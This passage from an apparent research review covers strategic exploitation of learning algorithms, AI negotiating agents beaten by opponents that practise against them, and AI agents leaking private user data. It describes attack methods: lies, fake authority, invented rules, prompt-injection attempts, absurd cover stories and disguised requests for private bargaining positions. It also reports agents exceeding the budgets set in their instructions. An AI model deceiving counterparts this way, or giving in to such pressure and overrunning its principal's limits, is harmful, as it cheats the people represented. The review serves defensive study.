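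Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, show how this standard can mislead. They consider exchanges that sell advertising space, where many auctions attract only one bidder and the seller's minimum price decides what that bidder pays. Suppose a buyer values each advert at 1 but refuses every price above 0.05. The algorithm finds that higher prices earn nothing and settles at 0.05 or below, and the faster it learns, the sooner the buyer gets this discount. The algorithm has no regret, because 0.05 was the best price against those refusals, but a truthful buyer would have paid nearly 1.

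Amin and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with what it would have earned from a truthful buyer. By this measure, a seller can learn successfully only if the buyer is much less patient than the seller. One of their algorithms starts at the highest price and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal, about 1% if there are 10,000 rounds. An impatient buyer soon stops holding out for a lower price. But if the buyer gives every round equal weight, no algorithm can prevent the seller's loss from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

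Whether a buyer's agent can exploit such a seller therefore depends on how long the buyer can keep refusing. A shop that restocks rice every week can refuse for a long time, but an advertiser promoting a film can't, because it needs to reach people before the release.

### Exploiting a buyer that learns

Buyers that learn can be exploited too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers that use "mean-based" algorithms, which nearly always pick the option with the highest total payoff so far. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

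In their example, with prices scaled up here by 100, an item is worth 25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 in a quarter and 100 in a quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. In each round it can bid or stay out, and it learns the price only after bidding. Over 600 rounds, a seller that charges the best fixed price earns 15,000.

The seller can earn more by giving the item away for 300 rounds and then charging 100 for the next 300. When the item is worth 50, the buyer gains 50 per round in the first half and loses 50 per round in the second. Its total gain from bidding stays positive until the very end, so it keeps bidding. When the item is worth 25, the buyer builds up a smaller gain in the first half and stops bidding at round 400. The seller earns 20,000. With more bidding options and careful timing, the seller could take nearly all of the item's value to the buyer,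 which is 30,000.

In the second half, the buyer regularly pays 100 for something worth 50. By the usual measure it still has no regret, because never buying would also have left it with nothing.

An agent that sees each price before accepting and never pays more than the item is worth is safe from this scheme, but not from others. Braverman and colleagues describe another pattern of prices that earns the seller 17,500 in the same example, even though the buyer never bids above its value. They give a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. Under this rule, the buyer also compares its results with what it would have gained by acting as it does when the item is worth less. A buyer with a value of 50 would notice that it stopped bidding at round 400 when its value was 25, and would do the same.

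*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis from sales to repeated games in general. Its benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by announcing its strategy first and letting the other player choose its best reply. A player who knows the game can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner, and in some games it can earn more against a mean-based learner.

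Deng and colleagues also identified three cases in which it cannot get more. The first is a game in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Haggling is not such a game, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. The second is a game in which the learner has only two actions. This does not protect Braverman's buyer, which has two options but chooses separately for each of its three values. The third is a game in which the learner has no "swap regret", meaning that for each action it took, no other action would have done noticeably better in the rounds where it took that one. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that a known conversion gives any ordinary no-regret algorithm this stronger property, so anyone who builds a bidding agent can use this protection.

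The exploiting player must know or discover the learner's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which discovering the best strategy to announce takes exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners. It takes far fewer against learners without swap regret, so the best strategy can be easier to discover against a learner that is harder to manipulate. The guarantee also weakens when there is more than one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the exploiting player gets less than its Stackelberg value.

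Spending caps make it harder for an agent to learn from repeated dealing. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), no algorithm with a budget can guarantee low regret against every possible sequence of play. The paper offers an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, which learns well against a counterpart with a fixed strategy and gives no extra profit to one that adapts.

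All of these results concern specific algorithms. They apply most directly to automated bidding, and Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's Bing search engine were consistent with no-regret learning. A language model that haggles in conversation may not follow any of these algorithms, so the theorems don't show whether it can be exploited.

### Deceiving a counterpart before it commits

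Commitment helped the seller in the ratchet example because the seller made its promise before learning anything about the buyer. If the seller studies the buyer first and commits afterwards, the buyer has a reason to mislead it during the study.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan et al., 2019) analyses games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The follower can act as though it had different preferences, so that the leader commits to a strategy that suits those invented preferences. Suppose a supplier makes ten small test offers before it fixes a price for a year's orders. A buyer that values the goods at 10 can refuse every test price above 4, and then buy at 4 all year. It gives up a few small trades for a much larger saving.

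*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) examines how far a follower can deceive the leader. The follower steers towards the outcome that is best for itself among all those it could make the leader regard as optimal.

This only works if the leader relies on the follower's behaviour for information. A supplier that can see what similar buyers pay elsewhere is harder to fool. Larger test orders would also help the supplier, since the buyer would lose more from each false refusal.

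### Steering a counterpart that adapts

So far the exploiting player has mostly taken advantage of how a learner interprets the past. It can also reward and punish the learner to shape what the learner does next. The standard setting for studying this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. In one version, each player receives 1 per round, and a player that cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gets 3 more. Each player ends the round with 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

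In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player gain a fixed multiple of what the other gains over mutual defection. With these payoffs, one such "extortion" strategy is to cooperate 60% of the time after the counterpart cooperates, and never after it defects. Each time the counterpart cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 1.8 on average, a gain of 0.8. The extorting player receives 3 and gives up 0.6 on average, a gain of 2.4, which is three times as much. A counterpart that looks only for its own best reply will learn to cooperate every time. It then averages 1.8 per round, while the extorting player averages 3.4.

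The strategy fails against a counterpart that would rather give up a small gain than accept an unfair split. If that counterpart keeps defecting, both players get 1, and the same happens when two extorting players play each other. The three-to-one ratio is also a long-run average, so it may not hold in a short game.

Opponent shaping targets how a counterpart learns, rather than relying on its incentives as extortion does. An ordinary learning agent treats its counterpart's behaviour as fixed and adjusts its own. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent also estimates how its behaviour will change the counterpart's next adjustment, and favours behaviour that will benefit it after that adjustment. When two LOLA agents played the prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last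 move. The method assumes that the agent knows how its counterpart learns, and it accounts for only the counterpart's next adjustment.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested a related method on language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. One was an ordinary learner, trained further after each block of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, was trained only after five blocks, so its training rewarded it for its effect on the learner over time. The shaper did not need to know the learner's training method.

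The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does. In the stag hunt, both do best if they choose the riskier option together.

| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
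| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned more than an extorting player could. An extorting player has to make cooperation worthwhile for its counterpart, which limits it to about 3.67 per round with these payoffs. The shaper got 3.96, and the learner got less than it could have by always defecting. During training, the shaper reduced its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew it.

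In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so Deng and colleagues' result implies that a no-regret learner would have lost almost nothing per round in the long run. The Gemma learner lost nearly every round, so its training evidently did not give it that protection.

Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, players settled on the safe but worse option in 90% of runs without a shaper, but reached the better one in every run with a shaper. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the learner also came to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1.

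The experiment used one small model and simple two-choice games, and the players could not talk to each other. The learner trained only on its games with the shaper. A deployed agent would be exposed in the same way only if its developer kept training it on its dealings with counterparts.

Language models can also adapt during a game without further training. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies. When an opponent changed its strategy partway through, the models responded within a few rounds. Adapting this quickly would help an agent stop cooperating with a counterpart that had turned on it, but it could also make it easier for a counterpart to steer the agent's behaviour.

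## How much do AI agents lose to a counterpart that adapts to them?

An agent can lose money in a negotiation because it is worse at bargaining than its counterpart, because the counterpart has learned how it behaves, or because the counterpart deceives it. These causes overlap, since a counterpart that practises on an agent may also learn which lies work on it.

### An opponent that practises

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, measured what an opponent gains from practice. The opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, played four simple economic games against six target models. A search program wrote variations on the opponent's instructions, tried each one against the target, kept the four that earned the most and varied those again. Over five rounds it could try about 60 sets of instructions.

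The program selected instructions only by the opponent's average profit. It had no list of known attacks, and nobody graded the conversations. The target's instructions stayed the same throughout. Wang and colleagues then had the opponent play 20 new games with the best instructions and 20 with its original ones.

In the bargaining game, two players have up to ten turns to divide 100 units. A deal costs each player 30, so neither should accept less than 30, and any deal leaves a surplus of 40 to share. If they fail to agree, both get zero. The table shows each side's average surplus, and the last column shows how the targets did after a repair described below.

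| Target | Opponent before practice | Opponent after practice | Target facing practised opponent | Target after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

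Before practice, the opponent got about half of the surplus. After practice, it averaged more than 40 units against five of the six targets, which is possible only if the target accepts less than its own cost. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 5 units out of 100 every time, although it would have been 25 units better off refusing.

GPT-5.2's averages include games that ended without a deal, which count as zero for both sides. For each of the other targets, the two averages add up to 40, so every game ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2, 39.1 and −13.1 add up to only 26, which is 65% of 40, so 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal and seven did not. In those 13 deals, the opponent made about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20.

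GPT-5.2 was therefore the only target that avoided some of the bad deals, but the ones it accepted were nearly as bad as those the weakest targets accepted. Kimi-K2 accepted a deal every time and lost much less. The opponent's average of 39.1 doesn't show these losses, because the opponent could have earned that much by taking almost the whole surplus and leaving the target no worse off.

The opponent also gained from practice in the other three games:

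- **A sale.** The opponent tried to rent computing time that was worth 80 to it and cost the seller 40. After practice, it averaged more than 40 against every target except GPT-5.2, so the other five sold below cost on average. GPT-OSS-120B's average price was no more than about 20.
- **A joint project.** Two players each gain 70 if their contributions add up to at least 100, and neither sees what the other has put in. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 every time, while the opponent paid nothing.
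- **A sealed-bid auction.** The item was worth 30 to both bidders, and the winner paid its own bid. Against Kimi-K2, the opponent's average profit rose from 4.45 to 27.35, so it was usually winning with a bid of only a few units.

### What the opponent learned to do

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by wording and had a language model label the groups. Some were ordinary haggling, such as extreme opening offers, claims of urgency and direct questions about the seller's lowest price. In others, the opponent invented rules, posed as an official in charge of the game or threatened penalties for further bargaining. It also gave false accounts of the scoring that could make a tiny share look like the larger one. Nobody had told the opponent to lie, but the search kept these messages because they improved the opponent's results.

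Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection. That seems to understate the role of injection, because in every game they label at least one group of messages as injection or as an attempt to override the target's instructions. They don't report how much profit each group brought in, so we can't tell how much of the opponent's profit came from lies and how much from hard bargaining.

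### Repairing the targets

Wang and colleagues also used the losing games to try to correct the target models' mistakes without retraining them. They picked games in which the target ended below zero or, in the auction, games in which the opponent made at least 25. They showed these to the target model, which wrote a short list of lessons from its recurring mistakes, and added the list to the top of its instructions.

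Against the same opponent, every repaired target made a profit in the bargaining game. Average results also became positive in the sale and the joint project. In the auction, the opponent no longer made 25 or more in any game.

The repair stopped the bargainers from accepting ruinous deals, but they still got only 1.55 to 9.30 of the 40 units, when an even split would have given them 20. A line of ordinary code that blocked any share below 30 would also have prevented the ruinous deals, and no message from the opponent could have overridden it.

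The main limit of the repair's testing is that Wang and colleagues mostly used the opponent whose attacks had supplied the lessons. An opponent that practised on the repaired target might find another weakness. They report, without figures, that in preliminary tests of this kind the repaired targets held up in most settings, but a minority needed more rounds of repair. They did not test the repaired targets with honest counterparts, so they can't rule out that the lessons also make an agent reject fair offers.

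### Thirty thousand unusual strategies

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft looked for weaknesses by trying a very wide range of strategies. They explain that language models asked for manipulative tactics mostly suggest familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. To get stranger ideas, they gave a model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects as remote from bargaining as Soviet history and climate science, and asked for bargaining strategies based on each one. This produced about 30,000 strategies. Many relied on an absurd story, such as a fictitious treaty that limits prices or a payment system that is mathematically unable to pay more.

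A GPT-5 buyer then used these strategies on a seller with ten coffee beans. Each bean was worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer, and the two had five turns to agree. Huang and colleagues counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean. When GPT-5 had earlier traded with itself 1,000 times without any special strategy, neither side made a loss.

With the strategies, Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations and GPT-5 in 0.5%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did so in 17.1%, and in some cases it lost nearly everything it had. These figures don't count negotiations where the buyer talked the seller down from, say, $6 to $4.10, because the seller still made a small profit.

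Huang and colleagues exaggerate when they say the strategies "consistently compromised" leading models, since a loss rate of 0.5% is one deal in 200. But an adaptive counterpart might do better than this average. If 150 of the 30,000 strategies work on GPT-5 every time, a counterpart that finds one of them can use it in every later deal. If every strategy instead works about once in 200 attempts, the counterpart learns almost nothing from a success. Repeating the successful strategies would show which is closer to the truth, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

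They suggest that odd stories work because developers prepare models for manipulation that works on people. The text that models learn from records human weaknesses, human raters judge what looks threatening, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. This gives a model practice in resisting familiar pressure, but not in handling stories that few people would believe. Since developers also train it to be helpful and to make sense of whatever it reads, it may go along with such a story instead of dismissing it.

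Huang and colleagues observed that models held firm against familiar tactics, which fits this explanation. But they give no loss rate for familiar tactics in the same market, so they haven't shown how much strangeness adds to the losses. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that strangeness isn't the whole explanation. False authority is a familiar trick, yet it was among the tactics that remained after a search for profitable ones against models much larger than Qwen3-4B. A familiar trick may work well once an opponent has had the chance to refine it.

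### Getting a counterpart to reveal its position

The MIT negotiation competition shows what an agent can gain by extracting private information during a conversation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of furniture in 180,098 negotiations. They all ran on the same model, so differences in their results came from their instructions.

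One agent disguised a request for its counterpart's private bargaining position as a technical instruction. It then pressed the counterpart whenever an offer was worse than the terms the counterpart had revealed. In an early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues found that this agent claimed more value than any other. Later accounts are a little more cautious. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes it as performing very well, especially at claiming value, while Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, calls it one of the most successful agents on that measure.

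These rankings don't measure how much the extracted information was worth. The agent also used a questioning technique from a well-known method for human negotiators, which may have contributed to its success. Its approach also left a poor impression on counterparts. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on that measure, which lowered its overall score in the competition. In a market where agents remember one another, it could also lose future deals.

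The overall winner instead worked through its priorities, the other side's likely aims and the point at which it should walk away before each negotiation. Its instructions also included safeguards to keep this reasoning from the counterpart. In the early analysis, it ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 97th for the impression it left, so an agent could claim nearly as much without tricking its counterpart into revealing a secret.

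Friendly agents generally did better than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Forceful agents got better terms but ended more negotiations without agreement. MIT Sloan describes an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics, and many counterparts walked away from it.

An agent can probe a counterpart by being friendly. MIT Sloan describes another agent, "Therapist 2.0", that was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned by listening to get as much value as it could. It reached deals, claimed value and still left a good impression. Counterparts that walked away from a ruthless agent would have had less reason to leave this one.

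### When one side has a weaker agent

An agent can also lose to a counterpart that is simply better at bargaining. Anthropic tested this in Project Deal, its office market. It gave the agents of 69 employees $100 each to spend, and the employees did not intervene once bargaining began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

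For the same item, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Employees didn't seem to notice this disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. That difference could be due to chance, but 28 people may also be too few to reveal a real preference.

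Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This is consistent with the MIT results, because the competitors there wrote and tested detailed instructions, while the employees stated a general preference in a short interview. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially adversarial, so the price differences reflect bargaining skill in a fairly friendly setting.

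An agent can make a poor trade even with an honest counterpart if it misjudges what its principal wants. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and let an agent trade for them. When Anthropic reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they served. Given two books, an agent ranked them in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

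*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured skill differences with older models and much larger purchases. The agents haggled over real electronics, vehicles and property. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, sold to three weaker ones, the buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bought from itself. When the weaker models were the sellers, they took in 7 to 14% less. The average purchase in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive property dominates these percentages, and they are a poor guide to what a weaker agent would lose when buying or selling a phone.

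### Agents that break their own budgets

Some agents in the same experiment agreed to deals that their instructions forbade. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Stronger models did so less often, but o3 still did in 2.7% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 2.2%. As sellers, the models accepted less than the wholesale cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and then agreed to pay $900.

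These failures can occur without manipulation, but a counterpart can make them more likely. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers most often sold below cost when the buyer had very little to spend and pressed for a price the seller should have refused.

Other buyers stayed within budget but paid more than the list price. When Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations, they often found that the seller had asked about the buyer's budget early on, and that this one question was enough to get the buyer to reveal it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way, while the other models sometimes did.

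Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The gap between the largest and smallest average discounts was nearly nine percentage points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this gap to agents bargaining less hard when they have money to spare, but part of it follows from the budget limits themselves. A buyer that can pay no more than the wholesale price must either get a large discount or make no deal, so its completed deals will show large discounts however well it bargains.

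### What practice adds on its own

To measure how much an agent loses to a counterpart that has learned about it, an experiment has to hold both agents' abilities constant and vary only what the counterpart has learned. Project Deal and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues varied the models instead, so they measured differences in skill, as did the 15,000-negotiation tournament. Microsoft's buyer could draw on a huge supply of stories but could not keep the ones that worked, so that test mostly measured deception. In the MIT competition, people could refine their agents in practice negotiations but could not train them against the rivals they would meet in the final.

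Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of adaptation. Their clearest evidence is the bargaining game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, so neither side had a better model. Before practice, the opponent got 20.25 of the 40 units, about half. After it practiced by searching for better instructions, it averaged 39.1, while the target lost 13.1. The target hadn't changed, so the search must account for the difference.

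This still doesn't show whether the opponent found a weakness peculiar to its target or a trick that works on most models. Wang and colleagues could have checked by trying the instructions developed against one target on the other five, but they report no such test. If the tricks are general, a counterpart can exploit an agent at their first meeting, and an agent that watches for repeated probing may detect nothing.

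The experiment also does not separate the effect of learning from that of deception, because many of the messages that survived the search were lies. Another experiment could separate them by letting the opponent practise but send nothing but offers.

Two earlier experiments show that an agent can gain from knowledge or practice without lying, though under narrower conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 did much better once it knew its counterpart's limit, but the researchers had told it the limit. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper learned to exploit its counterpart without exchanging messages, but only in simple two-choice games.

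### From test games to agents in use

Several features of Wang and colleagues' games made exploitation easier than it would be in many real markets. The opponent could practise freely, the target kept no record of earlier attempts, and no person had to approve a deal. The target also had no other sellers' prices to check claims against, a partial defence available to a shopping agent that compares ten shops.

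On the other hand, a real counterpart might be able to practise in private. If a seller's agent runs on a commercial model, a buyer can rent the same model and rehearse against it. The rehearsal would be less exact, because the buyer wouldn't know the seller's instructions or reservation price. But the seller would have nothing to detect, and the buyer could try many more than 60 sets of instructions.

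Human approval would prevent some losses better than others. Someone who reviews each purchase would probably stop an agent from paying $900 on a $500 budget, but may not notice an extra $2.45 on a $20 item, since the employees in Project Deal rated such deals as fair.

The models tested are another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues' targets were all available by March 2026, Microsoft's three sellers date from 2025, and some of Zhu and colleagues' models are older. More capable models have often resisted manipulation better. Huang and colleagues note that in Microsoft's earlier market tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injections that worked on GPT-4o and some smaller models. The 17.1% loss rate for Qwen3-4B is therefore a poor guide to what a leading model would lose today.

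But counterparts get better models too, and GPT-5.2 lost heavily to a practised opponent that was no more capable than it was. A newer agent that passes a fixed set of tests could still lose to an opponent that keeps searching for ways to beat it. None of these experiments tested an adaptive opponent against the leading models of late 2026, so how much those models would lose is unknown.

Evidence from real trade is thin. In August 2026, Anthropic described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Huang and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal account of journalists who used invented reasons and forged documents to get free snacks from an AI that ran a vending machine. The AI lost real stock, but to people rather than to other agents. None of these studies measured what commercial agents lose to one another in everyday use.

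## Do agents protect secrets and permissions when another agent keeps asking?

A counterpart may ask about a customer's health or travel plans, or try to get the customer's agent to cancel a booking. The agent can check a price offer against its reservation price, but it can't use a single number to decide which facts it may share or which actions it may take.

### Privacy depends on who is asking

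In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum set out *contextual integrity*, the view that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can reasonably share with a doctor but wouldn't expect a bank's loan officer to see.

On this view, whether an agent should share a fact depends on whose information it is, who would receive it and on what terms, so the agent can't rely on a list of forbidden topics. Suppose an agent books a holiday for someone who uses a wheelchair. The hotel needs to know about the wheelchair to offer a step-free room, but it shouldn't tell an advertiser. The company that sells the traveller foreign currency doesn't need to know.

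### Why an agent can't just stay silent

An agent can avoid leaking secrets by telling its counterpart nothing, but then it can't complete tasks such as booking a room. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that retreated into silence during training. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, shopping tasks in which a store's AI assistant asked about the customer, and they rewarded the model for not mentioning private facts. Within 16 training steps, it had almost stopped mentioning them.

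To test whether the store could still infer private facts the agent didn't mention, the researchers paired each customer with an invented one who had the same shopping task but different private details. Another model received the same information as the store and guessed which of the two customers the agent was serving. Random guesses would be right half the time. Even as the agent learned to stop mentioning private facts, the model guessed correctly in 66 to 94% of cases. Its accuracy fell to chance only after step 21, when the agent stopped answering the store's assistant.

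Sharma and colleagues found a similar trade-off in conversations where an agent had to share some of its user's facts and withhold others. Qwen3-4B shared the most necessary facts, 46%, but also revealed 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B revealed just 0.8% of those, but shared only about a quarter of the necessary ones. None of the seven models did well at both. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of nine models on office tasks, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate.

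### A provider that wants too much

In *CONVERSE*, Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025) tested what happens when the counterpart tries to get private information. In their simulation, an assistant plans a trip, buys a home or arranges insurance for one of 12 fictional users. It can read the user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. It deals with a service provider's agent, which offers real options but also pursues a hidden goal, such as learning the user's insurance number, over several turns of an otherwise ordinary conversation.

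In 611 of these 864 attacks, the provider's agent seeks private information. In the other 253, it tries to get the assistant to do something unauthorised or choose something the user doesn't want. GPT-5 judged each conversation by comparing it with a record of what the attack was meant to achieve.

Gomaa and colleagues sort private information by how closely it relates to the task. In one example, a couple is buying a home in Toronto, and the assistant can read an email in which Lisa tells her partner what she hopes to find. It contains all three kinds:

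- **Unrelated.** Lisa mentions her father's job title and employer. The seller's side has no use for these, so the assistant should leave them out.
- **Related but private.** She mentions a fertility appointment and their plans to have children. These help to explain what size of home they want, but nobody selling a home needs to know them.
- **Useful if generalised.** The couple needs two or three bedrooms and has money for the closing costs. The assistant should say so, without adding that Lisa's parents are contributing 25,000 Canadian dollars.

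The more relevant the information, the worse Claude Sonnet 4 protected it. Attacks on useful information obtained the raw details in 91% of property cases and 94% of insurance cases. The rates were 78% and 83% for related but private information, and 72% and 58% for unrelated information. In the property cases, the gap between related and unrelated information is small enough to be due to chance. Gomaa and colleagues don't give these rates for the other models.

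The assistants often gave exact details when a general answer would have been enough. In one case, a travel provider asked about climbing and diving equipment, supposedly for a safety check. The assistant listed what the traveller had bought, with dates, prices and shops, when it could have said only that she had her own equipment.

General wording can still hint at private information, however. The request for two or three bedrooms, for example, is some evidence that the couple wants children. In He and colleagues' shopping tasks, a user mentioned a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition". Even in conversations where an automated judge found no disclosures, the other model guessed the right customer 62 to 65% of the time. The CONVERSE judge checks for particular pieces of private text, so it could miss hints like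 this.

### Do more capable models leak more?

Gomaa and colleagues report that privacy attacks succeeded in 37 to 88% of cases, and that the other 253 attacks, which they call security attacks, succeeded in 2 to 60%. These ranges combine results for seven models on travel tasks with those for four models on all three kinds of task. The table shows the travel results, where all seven models faced the same attacks. The last column shows how much of the required plan each assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

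| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more. In support of this, the stronger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each leaked more than the same company's weaker model. Part of the difference may reflect how much work the agents did. Claude Haiku 3.5 left about a third of the plan unfinished, so it may have had fewer chances to leak.

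But Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 did and resisted nearly all the security attacks. An agent can therefore be useful without doing whatever its counterpart suggests.

Newer models weaken the link between capability and leakage further. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested eight models, some of them in more than one agent framework, the software that gives a model its tools. Every combination completed more than 93% of the tasks, but their leakage rates differed widely:

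- Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with Claude Code and 43.6% with OpenClaw.
- GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% with OpenClaw and 45.0% with OpenAI's own framework.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google's framework, leaked in 94.4%.

Opus 5 and Astra, which are among the most capable models in the test, leaked least. Sharma and colleagues also found that smaller models often leaked more than larger ones. But capability alone doesn't determine how much an agent reveals, because the same model can leak more or less depending on the software around it.

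These rates aren't directly comparable with CONVERSE's, because here the agent leaks private information without a counterpart asking for it, for example by including a candidate's background check in an update to a hiring manager. Guo and colleagues also kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked information, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Still, if agents volunteer this much, some of CONVERSE's successful attacks may have obtained facts that the assistant would have shared anyway. Gomaa and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

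The agents also protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit card details they should have withheld and 29% of the social security numbers, but 77% of the booking details and 85% of the personal preferences. A seller's agent trying to work out what a customer will pay can learn more from preferences and travel plans than from a card number.

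### Longer conversations and repeated attempts

Agents leak more secrets as conversations get longer. When Sharma and colleagues extended conversations from one turn to six, leakage rose as much as threefold. The other agents played ordinary roles, such as landlord or employer, and had no instructions to extract secrets.

Restarting a task also gives an agent more chances to leak. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, and the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, it rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk, it would have risen to about 86%, so the leaks must be concentrated in certain tasks where the agent fails repeatedly. A counterpart may therefore gain little by restarting the same conversation, but if it finds a weakness, it can probably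 exploit it more than once.

An agent may also be less careful when it is told it is dealing with another agent. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confidential records and told them who would receive the reply. The models leaked private data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was a person and 94.8% when it was an AI agent. Both rates are high because the scenarios were designed to draw out private data. In a less adversarial test, the rate was 12%.

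A follow-up test suggests the technical setting may matter as much as whether the recipient is an AI. GPT-4o also revealed more to a human software engineer than to an ordinary user, and the difference between how much it revealed to the engineer and to the agent could be due to chance. When replies had to follow a fixed data format, the models leaked about equally to people and agents. A similar follow-up on Llama 3.3 70B found no reliable effect.

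### Permission to act

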